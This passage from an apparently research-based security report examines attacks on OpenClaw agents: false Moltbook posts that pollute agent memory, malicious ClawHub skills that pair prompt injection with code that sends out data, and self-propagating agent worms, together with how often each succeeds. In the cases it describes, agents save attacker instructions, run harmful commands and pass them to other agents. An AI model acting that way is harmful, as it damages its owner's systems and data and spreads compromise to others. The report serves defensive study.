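Access to web search barely helped, lowering the average to about 44%. Agents could choose whether to search. Some didn't, and others did but still trusted the post. The Bold agent did worse on the financial tasks when it could search, but this may be chance, since there were only 12 trials with search and 12 without.

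### When the claim outlasts the session

In the second study, the agent read the false post and did some unrelated work, and then the owner asked it to save its notes. The researchers varied the wording of that request. They then started a new session and gave the agent the task. A third study repeated this with the false post among 19 harmless ones, on a board that kept growing. The table gives results without web search.

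| Owner's request to save | Saved, false post read alone | Later answer misled | Saved, 1 false post in 20 | Later answer misled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Casual hint | 27% | 18% | 9% | 4% |
| Polite request | 40% | 24% | 18% | 11% |
| Direct instruction to save what matters | 64% | 42% | 13% | 7% |
| Instruction to review the session and update the memory file | 91% | 76% | 29% | 18% |

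The often-quoted highest figures, 91% and 76%, come from trials in which the agent went straight to the false post, saw a moderator and every commenter agree with it, and then received the strongest request to save. With web search, the 76% fell to 42%. In the more realistic feed, the agent gave a misled answer in 18% of trials after the same request, or 11% with search.

The samples are small. The percentages are consistent with 45 trials per setting, one for each combination of nine cases and five personas. A result of 8 in 45 is compatible with a true rate from about 9% to 31%, so the study shows that the effect still occurs in a mixed feed but doesn't measure its size precisely.

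In the top row, which is the control, agents that had saved nothing never gave the false answer in a new session, so the saved note must have caused the later errors. Owners who never ask their agent to save anything may still be at risk, because OpenClaw may run a saving step by itself before it shortens a long context, and the study didn't vary that step.

### Why no injected instruction was needed

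None of the false posts contained instructions for an agent to act against its owner's wishes. The owner gave both instructions, first to save what was useful and later to recommend a version. The agent obeyed its owner both times but got the facts wrong.

This makes memory pollution hard for an injection filter to catch. The filter detects text written to take control of an agent, and a false recommendation reads much like a true one. The filter would need information about which version of the software is safe to tell them apart.

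An owner might still catch the error if the agent said where it got the information. When an agent searches the web to answer a question, it can cite the page, and the owner may notice that the source is an unknown forum. When an agent picks up a claim during a heartbeat, the source is often lost by the time the claim reaches memory. The session record shows which site the post came from, but the memory file may contain only a line recommending a version. The next session loads that line with the owner's notes, and the agent presents it as something it knows. Zhang and colleagues call this "source laundering" and compare it to people remembering a claim after forgetting who made it.

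The obvious remedy is to record the source with every memory. A newer experiment suggests that this is not enough.

### Bias with the source still attached

In *MEMORY Wins All* (written in 2026 for a 2027 conference), Seo, Choi and colleagues tried to change agents' opinions through social media comments. They ran OpenClaw on a private copy of Moltbook and tested seven models. The comments supported a brand, a rumour, a policy or a politician, and contained no instructions. For each of six models, later answers took the attacker's side at least 96% of the time on average. For GPT-5.5, the strongest model tested, the figure was 91%.

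The agents repeated the opinions even though the saved notes included a label identifying them as social media comments. Labeling a claim's source can help an owner trace it, but won't necessarily make the model give the claim less weight.

These rates are higher than those on MissClaw, but the attack also required the owner to install a skill that the attacker had written. The skill, which passed ClawHub's automated checks, summarised social media feeds as advertised but also secretly picked out the attacker's comments and saved them in a format that the agent would later consult. Without the skill's help, the hostile comments had little effect among many ordinary ones. When the researchers removed both the secret selection and the special format, one model took the attacker's side in only 3% to 22% of answers. In three of the four subject areas, that was below its rate with an empty memory.

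With an empty memory, GPT-5.5 already agreed with the attacker 42% of the time, because many questions had only two sides and it usually picked one. The attack therefore accounts for about 49 percentage points of the headline figure.

Ordinary comments may shift an agent's answers a little even without an attacker. In a side experiment, Seo and colleagues had an agent summarise real Reddit discussions and then answer questions about them. Its answers leaned towards the chosen side in 55% of cases, compared with 45% when its memory was empty. The shift was uneven, and on celebrity rumours it reversed.

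The model's existing knowledge gave it some protection. When the saved note supported a well-known conspiracy theory, GPT-5.5 went along with it in 28% of cases. The rate rose to 63% when the researchers replaced the famous names with invented ones. This may help explain the results on MissClaw, where the agents had to judge invented services, nonexistent papers and minor software versions. An agent is probably easiest to mislead about the kind of obscure detail that an owner would ask it to look up.

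### A false software recommendation, step by step

One of Zhang and colleagues' software cases concerns passport-saml, a library programmers use to let people log in to several services with one account. Version 3.2.1 has a flaw (CVE-2022-39299) that can let an attacker bypass the check on login signatures. Version 3.2.2 fixes it. The case could unfold over a working week as follows.

1. On Monday night, the heartbeat wakes the agent, which reads a software board on Moltbook. A pinned post says that version 3.2.1 has passed every test and that all teams should adopt it. Four commenters report that it works well for them.
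2. The heartbeat ends without a message to the owner, and the post stays in the context window.
3. On Tuesday, the owner uses the same session for other work and then asks the agent to save any useful findings. The agent adds a line to its memory file recommending version 3.2.1.
4. On Friday, the owner starts a new session, and the runtime loads the memory file.
5. The owner asks which version of the library to install, and the agent recommends 3.2.1 without mentioning Moltbook.
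6. The owner installs it, and the company's login system now has a publicly known flaw.

The attacker has not accessed the owner's computer, and still has to find a service that runs the flawed version to profit. But the same post may have reached many other agents, and the attacker doesn't need to know which of them saved it.

The owner could interrupt this sequence by checking a public list of vulnerabilities before installing the library. Giving the agent web search doesn't ensure it will check. With the strongest request to save, agents that had read only the false post still recommended the flawed software in 60% of trials when search was available.

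### Which records would reveal it

Friday's conversation contains only a question and a wrong answer, so the error looks like an ordinary model mistake. To find the cause, the owner has to trace the error back through several records.

- **The memory file's history** shows when the line about version 3.2.1 appeared. A plain text file doesn't keep its earlier versions, so the owner needs a version control system or regular dated copies.
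- **The full session record**, including results from tools, shows what the agent had read before it wrote the line. The chat window isn't enough, because it leaves out the heartbeat's requests and the text that came back.
- **A log of web requests** gives the address of the post and the time of the visit. It can survive after the runtime has shortened or pruned the session record, as OpenClaw has proposed to do with uneventful heartbeats.
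- **Moltbook's own records** show who wrote the post and comments, and whether anyone edited them afterwards. Only the operator can supply these.

If the session record is gone, the owner can still delete the false line but may not be able to tell what else came from the same board. Asking the agent where it learned something does not replace the record, because the answer is only a guess once the source is no longer in the model's context.

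Immediate actions leave traces in different logs. A visit to an attacker's page appears in the log of web requests, a command appears in the runtime's record of tool calls, and a sent email appears in the email provider's log. The provider will attribute the email to the owner, so the owner has to compare the time it was sent with the agent's heartbeat times to tell whether the agent sent it.

An automated check can also inspect the notes an agent saves to memory as it writes them. Seo and colleagues had a model look for one-sided opinions in new notes. It caught 82.1% of the planted notes and wrongly flagged 5.6% of the harmless ones. At those rates, if one note in twenty were hostile, more than half of the warnings would be false alarms. The researchers designed the check to detect opinions and did not test it on plain factual errors, such as a wrong version number.

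### What a replica cannot show about the live site

An experiment on a replica can show that a post caused an error, because the researchers control everything else the agent reads, but it can't show how often this happens on Moltbook. The 18% rate applies to agents that visited the right board, received a strong request to save, and later got a question on that exact subject. If only one agent in six saw the post, as estimated for Zenity's five-minute window, the rate would fall to about 3% of all agents checking the site. That assumes every owner then made the same request and asked the same question, which most would not. A pinned post on a quiet board could reach a much larger share of that board's readers.

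The MissClaw agents all used one small model, while agents on Moltbook use many models and have personas, tools and habits that no outsider can list. Attackers on Moltbook can also see which posts get replies and adjust their approach, whereas the false posts on MissClaw never changed. Moderators and other agents on Moltbook may push back on a false claim, and in the experiment a single comment expressing doubt made a large difference.

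Even a replica's software may differ from Moltbook's. MissClaw uses Moltbook's published code, but Zenity Labs noticed that the live site's "Hot" list didn't behave as that code implied. A replica could therefore show agents different posts than they would see on Moltbook.

A live test avoids these problems, but testers can't inspect strangers' memory files, and the test affects agents whose owners never agreed to take part. Zenity's test was designed to be harmless, but it used some of those owners' computing budget and put their agents' approximate locations on a public map. Testers can avoid these effects by having their own agents read existing content on the live site and planting test posts only on a replica.

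Results from either kind of test can also go out of date within weeks. *Form Without Function* compared archived copies of Moltbook's instruction files and found six changes between the end of January and early March. After Moltbook completely redesigned its heartbeat instructions around 1 March, the number of posts fell by 48%. The comparison covers only four days after the change, so the drop may have had other causes. But a replica built in February would have kept sending its agents the old instructions, so its results would describe a routine that agents on the live site no longer followed.

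## Vetting skills and remotely loaded instructions

An agent is supposed to follow a skill, unlike a post on Moltbook, because the agent's owner installed the skill for that purpose. Once a malicious skill is installed, its author no longer has to trick the agent into treating a stranger's words as instructions.

### How a skill gains authority

A skill is a folder that contains a file of written instructions, named SKILL.md, and sometimes scripts and reference material. Installing the skill copies this folder to the owner's machine. The agent then sees a short description of the skill, and if the description fits a task, the runtime loads the full instructions into the context window. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) describes an installed skill as part of the agent's "effective program".

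By default, a skill has all of the agent's permissions. Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, notes that a skill can act through any account the agent is logged in to. A weather skill can therefore read the owner's email if the agent can.

Agents sometimes choose and install skills themselves. In March 2026, the security company Silverfort found that anyone could inflate a skill's download count on ClawHub, and used this flaw to push a test skill to the top of the rankings. According to Tencent's *We Scanned 50,000 Skills* (2026), OpenClaw agents looking for a tool preferred the skills with the most downloads, so an attacker could reach these agents without persuading a person.

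### Why malware scanners miss the instructions

VirusTotal, the best-known scanning service, runs about 70 antivirus engines that look for known malware and web addresses with a bad reputation. A plain English instruction for an agent to send a file somewhere matches neither, and many harmless skills contain similar instructions.

Even a careful reader can miss the harm by looking at the text and the code separately. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Instructions to Exploits*, describe a skill for editing PowerPoint files. After the agent saves a presentation, the instructions require it to run a "backup" script, which uploads the file to a stranger's server. The instruction looks routine, and the script could belong to any upload tool. Only together do they show that the skill takes the owner's presentation. (The skill comes from a public collection called promptinject-agent-skills,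 so it was probably a demonstration.)

Zhao and colleagues built a scanner for such cases. A language model translates each written step into a simple statement, such as "read this file" or "send this data". The scanner combines these statements with the code in one graph and uses fixed rules to trace where the data goes. In a test on 117 malicious and 117 harmless skills, it caught 95.2% of the malicious ones, and 80.2% of its warnings were correct. On ClawHub, it flagged 2,473 skills, and the researchers confirmed 627 of them, about one in four, as malicious. Malicious skills are much rarer on ClawHub than in the test, so false alarms can make up a larger share of the warnings.

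### Malicious skills found on ClawHub

According to the consultancy Team 400 (2026), ClawHub at first let anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old publish skills without review. Attackers soon took advantage of this, and ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026) reports that researchers found more than 230 malicious skills on ClawHub and GitHub between 27 January and 1 February.

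The security company Koi (2026) audited all 2,857 skills on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones, 335 of them from a campaign it named ClawHavoc. These skills posed as cryptocurrency wallet trackers, YouTube tools and similar software. Their documentation listed a prerequisite to install, which was actually a program that steals passwords, browser data and wallets.

At about the same time, *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026) reported only 76. The count was lower because the researchers included only skills they had confirmed by hand and did not have time to review everything their scanner flagged.

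| Data from (2026) | Source | Skills examined | Malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early February | Koi | 2,857 | 341 | 11.9% |
| 3 February | Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984 | 76 | 1.9% |
| 16 February | Koi | More than 10,700 | 824 | About 7.7% |
| 20 April | Zhao and colleagues | 66,157 | 627 | 0.9% |
| 31 May | Koc and colleagues | 67,453 | 206 | 0.3% |

The share fell partly because ClawHub grew more than twentyfold, but the rows are based on different methods. The May figure comes from ClawHub's own automated verdicts, whereas Zhao and colleagues reviewed their cases by hand.

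The April figure may also include skills that were no longer available. One account published 354 of the 627, the same number of malicious skills that *ASTELD* (2026) attributes to it in the February campaign. Tencent found in April that ClawHub had removed most of the early, obvious malicious skills, so the April collection may contain archived copies. By 15 July, Zhao and colleagues could find only 23 of the 627 in the registry, all labelled malicious or suspicious.

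Some reports attribute 1,184 malicious skills to ClawHavoc. Tencent also reports 247,693 installations and $2.3 million in stolen cryptocurrency, but does not explain how either figure was measured. The installation figure calls for particular caution because people could fake ClawHub's download counts.

Attackers kept getting malicious skills onto ClawHub after it introduced scanning in February. Unit 42 found five between then and May that ClawHub had not blocked. Two used almost the same fake prerequisite as ClawHavoc, and one of these was marked "Pass". Another of the five got agents to pool cryptocurrency in the operator's wallet for a token scheme. ClawHub deleted all five after Unit 42 reported them.

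### How malicious code and prompt injection work together

The report by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues at the security company Snyk is dated 5 February 2026 and appeared on a preprint server in May. They sampled from a historical copy of ClawHub and the 100 most used skills on another registry, skills.sh. After reading hundreds of skills, they defined risk categories and built a detector for each, combining language models with fixed rules. They then reviewed flagged skills by hand and confirmed that 76 were malicious.

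| What the detectors found | Top 100 on skills.sh | All of ClawHub | Confirmed malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious code | 0% | 5.3% | 100% |
| Suspicious downloads | 0% | 10.9% | 100% |
| Prompt injection | 0% | 2.6% | 91% |
| Reading content from third parties | 9% | 17.7% | 54% |
| Loading code or instructions from a remote address | 2% | 2.9% | 21% |

All the confirmed malicious skills contained malicious code, and 91% also used prompt injection. The injection prepares the agent to accept code that a person would probably refuse to run. The code then does things that text alone cannot, such as installing a program that keeps running after the conversation ends.

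In a Cisco test, Chang, Narajala and Habler ran a third-party skill called "What Would Elon Do?" on OpenClaw, and Cisco's scanner reported nine problems, two of them critical. The skill had the agent silently run a command that sent data to a server the skill's author controlled. It also contained a prompt injection to make the agent ignore its safety rules and run the command without asking. Someone had inflated the skill's popularity until it ranked first in the registry. Cisco doesn't report the model or the number of trials, so the test shows that the attack can work but not how often.

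The 100% figure has a similar limit. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found the 76 skills by checking what their own detectors had flagged, so the sample excludes any malicious skill that the detectors missed. The missed skills may include some that do harm through written instructions alone. The researchers warn that this "natural language malware" is possible and takes little technical expertise to write.

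Their detectors for the three most serious categories raised no false alarms on the 100 popular skills, but with a sample that small, the true false-alarm rate could still be about 3%. On a registry of 67,000 skills, that would mean about 2,000 false alarms.

### Moltbook's own skill

A skill that loads instructions from a remote address can change after the owner has read it. Moltbook's skill works this way. The version that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues reproduce updates as follows:

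1. During a routine visit, the agent asks Moltbook's site for the current version number of the skill.
2. If the number differs from the one it saved earlier, the agent downloads new copies of the skill and the heartbeat instructions.
3. The agent overwrites its local files with these copies.
4. From then on it follows the new instructions, with the owner's permissions.

Suppose Moltbook discovered that its instructions were leading agents to post private information. The operator could add a warning and raise the version number, and active agents would load the correction on their next visit, with no software update. An intruder who controlled the same address could use the same steps to ask agents for their owners' files. Agents cannot reliably tell the correction from the attack, because both come from the address they are instructed to trust.

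Beurer-Kellner and colleagues say the operator could hijack 1.5 million users this way, but that figure counts all registered agents, whether or not they are active. They report no misuse of the channel, and a model may refuse a blatantly harmful instruction.

But subtler instructions probably have considerable influence. In *What Do AI Agents Talk About?*, Dube, Zhu and colleagues (2026) analysed 361,605 Moltbook posts and inspected how OpenClaw assembles an agent's context. They concluded that what agents write depends mainly on identity files, behavioural instructions and the structure of the context window. Whoever edits the instructions can therefore steer conversation across the site without having agents do anything they would recognise as an attack.

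Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend that skills be self-contained and updated through the registry. Moltbook would then publish each change as a new version on ClawHub, where scanners could check it before agents received it. This would slow the response to an emergency. Moltbook could instead sign each update with a key kept off its web server. If the runtime checked the signature, an intruder on the server could not issue false instructions, but a dishonest operator still could.

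Other publishers have already exploited remote content. Among the five skills that Unit 42 found, one posed as a financial adviser. It required the agent to download a list of about 60 products from the publisher's site before answering any financial question, and to recommend them through links that earned the publisher a commission. The publisher could change the list at any time after installation. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) describes a June demonstration in which a security company got a harmless-looking skill through every check and then replaced the instructions behind its link.

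Removing a malicious skill may not undo its effects. *MalSkillBench* (2026) describes skills that, after a single use, made every later session fetch and run attacker-controlled code, even if the owner never used the skill again.

### What each check catches

| Check | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Review before listing | Known malware, dangerous code, a mismatch between a skill's description and its contents | Content that the skill downloads later |
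| Signature | Files that someone changed after signing | Harmful files from the real publisher, and remote content |
| Pinned version | Malicious updates | Problems in the pinned version, and remote content |
| Declared permissions, enforced by the runtime | Actions outside the declared limits | Misuse of permitted files and addresses |
| Scanning after installation | Skills that researchers identify as malicious later | Harm done before the scan |

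The results of **review before listing** depend heavily on the choice of scanner. Koc and colleagues, who work for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, compared three scanners on 67,453 skills: VirusTotal, ClawHub's own search for dangerous code patterns, and NVIDIA's SkillSpector, which also uses a language model to assess instructions and declared capabilities. No two scanners agreed on more than 10.4% of the skills that either flagged, and only 468 skills were flagged by all three.

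VirusTotal flagged 72.8% of the 206 skills that ClawHub judged malicious, while SkillSpector flagged only 6.8%. This doesn't prove that VirusTotal is more accurate, because a language model made nearly all the final judgements with the scanners' results as input. SkillSpector flagged almost half of all skills, including about a third of those that ClawHub judged clean, so ClawHub could not block everything SkillSpector flagged. ClawHub judged 50 of the 206 malicious from their origin and moderation history, although no scanner had flagged them. None of the three scanners fully observes what an agent does when it uses a skill.

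Signatures show who published a skill and whether its files have changed. NVIDIA's signature on its own verified skills covers every file. Signing only one file gives much weaker protection. ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) describes fake skills that contained a genuine, validly signed updater for the text editor Notepad++, which then loaded a malicious file placed beside it.

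A trusted publisher can also make mistakes. ClawHub marked a skill for controlling Roku devices as suspicious because it included poorly disclosed ways to send it commands. A well-known OpenClaw maintainer had written the skill, so a signature would have been valid. As Irregular points out, signing an agent's tools also does not protect it from hostile text in the posts it reads.

**Pinning** a skill means staying on one version instead of accepting updates automatically. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports on attackers who cloned skills and later added code to steal credentials. Pinning a clean version would have kept that code out, but it also blocks security fixes. Moltbook's skill has the agent overwrite the skill's own files, so pinning it gives little protection unless the runtime prevents the change.

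**Declared permissions** help only if they are specific. Tencent counted 27,818 skills that declared network access. It reports this as 74.6% of its sample, but it would be about 56% of the 50,000 skills it says it scanned. Either way, the declaration is too common to distinguish dangerous skills from safe ones. A list of permitted web addresses would be more useful. In the PowerPoint example, the runtime could block the upload if the stranger's server was not on the list.

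Even a specific list would not make Moltbook's skill safe. Limiting the skill to Moltbook's address would stop the agent from sending a file elsewhere, but the agent could still publish the file's contents on Moltbook. To enforce the limit, the runtime would also have to identify which skill prompted each action, which is difficult when all the instructions share a context window.

**Scanning after installation** can catch what earlier checks missed. Koi offers a tool that checks installed skills against its list of malicious ones. That list more than doubled in the first half of February. Koi also found malicious skills posing as security scanners, so owners should check where such a tool comes from. Unit 42 recommends watching for connections to addresses that a skill's documentation doesn't mention. That method would probably have missed the false financial adviser, whose instructions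 named the address it used.

For most owners, the safest choice is probably a self-contained skill pinned to a version they have reviewed, because the agent then follows the same text that the owner and the scanners checked. Moltbook's skill cannot meet this standard while it updates itself from the site.

### What ClawHub does now

ClawHub added VirusTotal and its own review system, ClawScan, in February. On 1 June, OpenClaw announced that every new version of a skill must go through checks before it appears in the catalogue. Each skill also gets a Skill Card showing who published it, where it came from, what it can do and what ClawScan found.

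The checks have since changed. In July, OpenClaw's *Security Audits* listed SkillSpector, VirusTotal and ClawScan's risk analysis. By late November, it listed Tencent's scanner, A.I.G, in place of VirusTotal, without giving a reason. VirusTotal had flagged most of the skills judged malicious in May, so ClawHub should test whether the new combination catches the same ones. The November list does not include signatures, which Koc and colleagues described in June as proposed but not yet implemented.

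A.I.G cannot inspect compiled Python files, so for now ClawHub rejects skills that contain them. This is sensible, because an incomplete scan gives no reason to trust a skill.

The audit result indicates how cautious owners should be, and a separate risk level describes how much power the skill has. A "Pass" means ClawHub found no visible issue above low risk, but OpenClaw warns that it is not a guarantee. A case from another registry supports this warning. Zahn reports in *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer* that skills.sh still listed one of the fake skills in late November after it had passed three security scans.

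ClawHub also takes reports from users, hides or holds suspicious listings, and bans publishers. It checks daily for signs of abusive publishing and automatically penalizes some repeat cases after a warning. But according to OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety*, ClawHub does not repair other people's skills. Someone who finds an honest mistake in a skill has to report it to the publisher and wait for a new version.

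## Estimating whether an attack would spread between agents

A malicious post or skill normally compromises only the agents that its author can reach. A self-propagating attack, also called a worm, makes each compromised agent pass the attack on to others. It can keep growing after the attacker stops, as long as each compromised agent infects more than one other on average before its owner cleans it up.

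### Persistence, execution and propagation

A worm has three stages:

1. **Persistence.** The agent saves the attacker's instructions where it will read them again, for example in a workspace file.
2. **Execution.** The agent carries out the harmful action, such as running a command.
3. **Propagation.** The agent sends the instructions to other agents, which may save them in turn.

In 2024, Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi published Morris II, an experiment that demonstrated all three with email assistants. It was named after the Morris worm, which spread across the internet in 1988. The assistants stored incoming emails and looked up old ones when drafting replies. A hostile email contained instructions for the assistant to copy the email into its reply and add private information. The recipient's assistant then stored that reply, and the process could start again.

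*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) summarises an updated version of the experiment, which used 2,000 emails from 20 Enron employees. In one setup, about one in five emails the assistants wrote compromised another assistant. Over a chain of 20 hops, copying and data theft succeeded almost every time with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while success fell to 64% with Gemini 1.5 Pro.

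The researchers had built these assistants themselves, and some of the tests relied on someone sending the drafted reply. The hostile email also did nothing until an assistant happened to look it up. An attacker can persist more reliably in OpenClaw, because the runtime loads the workspace files at the start of every session.

### AgentWorm on unmodified OpenClaw

*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a worm that uses these files, built by a different group from the one that built MissClaw. The group ran several unmodified copies of OpenClaw's March 2026 version on an isolated computer, where the agents could reach one another only through a simulated group chat.

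The researchers infected the first agent by hand. It then tried to get a second agent to add new steps to the workspace file that holds its operating rules. Some of these steps ran a harmful action at the start of each session. Another told the agent to pass the instructions on whenever it replied or used a tool in a shared channel. The infected agent could use one of three routes:

- **Web page.** It shared a link to a page containing the instructions.
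- **Skill.** It recommended a malicious skill whose setup steps added the instructions.
- **Direct message.** It sent the instructions as text, then asked to see the other agent's copy and corrected any differences.

The harmful action was to collect information about the computer, waste its processing power, or fetch new orders from the attacker's website. The experiment had 2,250 trials across five models, with 50 trials of each combination. A trial succeeded only if the agent saved the instructions, carried out the action after a restart, and then passed the instructions on in reply to a routine message.

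| Route | MiniMax-M2.5 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GLM-5 | Nemotron-3-Super | Kimi-K2.5 | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web page | 66% | 73% | 39% | 42% | 37% | 51% |
| Skill | 91% | 89% | 90% | 87% | 53% | 82% |
| Direct message | 96% | 71% | 39% | 39% | 31% | 55% |
| All routes | 84% | 78% | 56% | 56% | 40% | 63% |

The route of an attack matters. GLM-5 resisted most attacks delivered through web pages and direct messages but followed the malicious skill in 90% of trials. However, the researchers had installed the skill packages in advance, so the 82% figure mainly measures how agents treat a malicious skill they already have. It is much weaker evidence of how readily they would install one on another agent's recommendation.

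None of the five models comes from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, so the experiment did not test the strongest closed models.

The worm's success seems to have depended on the harmful action, although Zhang and colleagues conclude that it did not. The worm succeeded in 69% of trials where the action was collecting information and 57% where it was fetching new orders. With 750 trials of each, this difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The difference was largest for GLM-5. When the instructions came by direct message, the worm succeeded in 62% of trials for collecting information and 16% for fetching new orders.

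An agent can also spread the worm without doing the harm itself. Kimi-K2.5 saved the instructions in 65% of trials and passed them on in 55%, but carried out the action in only 48%, because it often refused to run the command after the restart. An owner who looks only for harmful commands would miss agents that spread the worm this way.

In a separate test, the researchers followed 90 chains of infection for up to five hops. The average chain reached 4.8 hops through skills, 4.1 through web pages and 3.0 through direct messages. Skills and web pages stayed the same from one agent to the next, but with direct messages each agent had to write the instructions out again. The wording weakened along the way, so an order from a coordinator might become a suggestion from a peer. The chains apparently ran on MiniMax-M2.5, the experiment's default model and the easiest to infect, so the results are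 probably close to the worst case among the five models.

### Spread between different agent programs

Moltbook is open to agents that don't run on OpenClaw, so a worm there might have to cross from one runtime to another. In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, Zha and Wang (2026) tested this in May with three open-source agent programs, which they left unnamed while the maintainers worked on fixes. One message from an ordinary account started a chain of three infected agents in each program and another chain that crossed between programs. After the first message, the heartbeat triggered the spread without anyone's help.

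Agents followed hostile text more often when it came from a heartbeat or task list than when it came from an identity or memory file. Zha and Wang suggest this happens because the runtime presents the list as part of a user's message, which models are trained to treat as a direct request. They describe the two rates only as "high" and "lower".

They also removed permissions from one of the programs. Without permission to send messages, an infected agent kept the instructions but could not pass them on. Without permission to write files, it could still pass them on during the current session but could not save them for the next. An owner who blocks only messaging or only file writing therefore stops only part of the attack.

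This study shows that a worm can cross between programs, but it gives little basis for estimating how often. It reports 100% success with both models it tested, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash, but not the number of trials. Both models were small and already old by May 2026. Zha and Wang also warn that every agent within reach could be infected "within minutes" if heartbeats are frequent, but report no times. With a 30-minute heartbeat, three hops could take up to an hour and a half.

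### The epidemic model

Zhang and colleagues use a standard model from the study of disease to estimate how far AgentWorm would spread. Infected agents can recover, but can then catch the worm again. The model has three quantities:

- *k* is the number of other agents that each infected agent contacts in one cycle of interaction.
- *s* is the share of those contacts that lead to a new infection.
- *g* is the share of infected agents that owners clean in each cycle.

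Early in an outbreak, when almost every contact is still uninfected, each infected agent produces *ks* new infections per cycle. Counting the original agent, there are now 1 + *ks* infected agents, and a share 1 − *g* of them remain after cleaning. The worm dies out only if (1 + *ks*)(1 − *g*) is below 1, which is the same as

1 + *ks* < 1 / (1 − *g*).

Suppose 100 agents are infected, each contacts five others, and 63% of contacts succeed. The 500 contacts cause 315 new infections, for a total of 415. Owners must clean 315 of the 415, or about 76%, to get back to 100. For the worm to die out, they would have to clean a larger share than that in every cycle.

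If owners clean only 5% per cycle, the outbreak grows when the same 100 agents cause more than about five new infections per cycle. Five out of 500 contacts is 1%, so the success rate would have to fall from 63% to below about 1% for the outbreak to shrink.

| Success rate per contact | Cleaning needed per cycle with 5 contacts | Cleaning needed per cycle with 1 contact |
|---|---|---|
| 84% (MiniMax-M2.5) | 81% | 46% |
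| 63% (all five models) | 76% | 39% |
| 40% (Kimi-K2.5) | 67% | 29% |
| 5% | 20% | 5% |
| 1% | 5% | 1% |

Zhang and colleagues project how far the worm would spread among 40,000 OpenClaw agents with five contacts each. If owners cleaned 5% per cycle, the share of infected agents would eventually level off at 95% to 97%. If they cleaned half, it would level off at 37% to 58%, depending on the model. Both projections depend on the assumption that a cleaned agent is as easy to infect as before. If owners also removed the weakness, each repair would leave fewer agents that the worm could infect.

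The projected speed is less clear. Zhang and colleagues say in one place that almost all agents running MiniMax-M2.5 would be infected after about five cycles, and in another that this would take seven or eight. The longer estimate fits their model better, because the number of infected agents can grow at most 5.2-fold per cycle. Starting from one agent, it could reach only about 3,800 after five cycles.

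The paper also doesn't specify how long a cycle lasts. If it is the four hours between an agent's visits to Moltbook, eight cycles take 32 hours. At 5% per cycle, owners would clean half of all infected agents within about 54 hours, which seems optimistic for people who may not look at their agent's files for weeks.

### Contacts, differences between agents, and laboratory rates

The figure of five contacts is an assumption that Zhang and colleagues call conservative. It fits a set of group chats better than a public feed. If 12,000 active agents on Moltbook each fetched 15 posts six times a day, they would make about 1.08 million post fetches a day, or roughly 108 for each of 10,000 new daily posts. But a post read alongside 14 others is much less likely to infect an agent than a private conversation with repeated follow-ups. On a feed, the number of contacts (*k*) may therefore be far above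 five and the chance of infection per contact (*s*) far below 63%, so both have to be estimated.

Contacts between agents are also uneven. Most posts get little attention, while the posts stuck in Moltbook's "Hot" list reached most visiting agents for weeks. Most outbreaks would therefore probably die out early, but one that got into a popular post could grow much faster than one would expect from the average. In a small group chat, by contrast, an infected agent soon runs out of new agents to infect because it keeps meeting the same ones.

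**Differences between agents.** The model gives every agent the same chance of infection. Matsuoka uses an invented example with two groups to show how this assumption can hide an outbreak. On average, an infected agent in the well-connected group infects 0.75 others in its own group and 0.40 in a more isolated group. An infected agent in the isolated group infects 0.45 others in its own group and 0.55 in the well-connected group. The worm would die out in either group alone, because each infected agent would infect fewer than one other. Together, the groups keep reinfecting each other, and the number of infections grows by about 9% per generation.

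A worm can also persist in a mostly resistant population by spreading among a small vulnerable group. Suppose 95% of agents were immune and the rest were as easy to infect as MiniMax-M2.5. The average success rate would be only 4.2%, but with five contacts and 5% cleaning, that is still above the 1% threshold. The worm could therefore persist, though it could never infect more than 5% of agents.

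AgentWorm's success rates come from laboratory tests, where conditions were easier than an attacker would face on Moltbook. The infected agent could converse for up to eight turns and make three attempts, and the extra attempts raised the success rate with every model. No unrelated messages distracted the other agent, and no person was watching the chat. Zhang and colleagues accept that a real worm would spread more slowly and succeed less often at each hop.

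In one respect, however, the estimate is too low, because the 63% includes only agents that also carried out the harmful action, and an agent can spread the worm without doing so. On average, the five models passed the instructions on in about 73% of trials. At that rate, owners would have to clean about 79% of infected agents per cycle, even under the experiment's own conditions.

### Persuading agents to pass on an idea

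*Mind Viruses*, published in August 2026, provides the strongest evidence that such attacks would not spread easily. The researchers, most of them connected with Anthropic, studied ideas and goals that agents adopt and then recommend to other agents.

AgentWorm disguises its instructions as a routine setup step. It can spread them through a web page or skill, where the text stays the same and no agent has to repeat it accurately. The attacks in *Mind Viruses* had to persuade an agent to adopt an idea or task and pass it on in conversation. AgentWorm's direct messages also depended on agents passing them on, and they too became less effective as agents reworded them.

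The researchers developed the attacks by having a model rewrite them repeatedly and keeping the versions that spread best. They first tested the attacks on a team of six coding agents, one of which was infected from the start. A message promoting whale conservation spread widely. A message promoting AI rule over humans spread with DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Haiku 4.5.

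In a second setup, agents met in pairs and lost their conversation history after each meeting, so an idea could survive only in their files. Many of the ideas changed as agents retold them. In one case, a message about American dominance became one about the importance of the agents' computer system. Attacks that told agents to copy the text word for word survived better.

Harmful content did not always fail. Four attacks aimed at specific actions spread with both Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. They got agents to

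- save an advertisement for a cryptocurrency,
- secretly mark files when saving changes to code,
- delete a user's files, or
- run an installation script from an unknown source.

These attacks worked by presenting the action as helpful, for example as cleaning up after a previous user. An attack designed to steal secrets failed completely against Claude Haiku 4.5 but had some success against Gemini 3 Flash.

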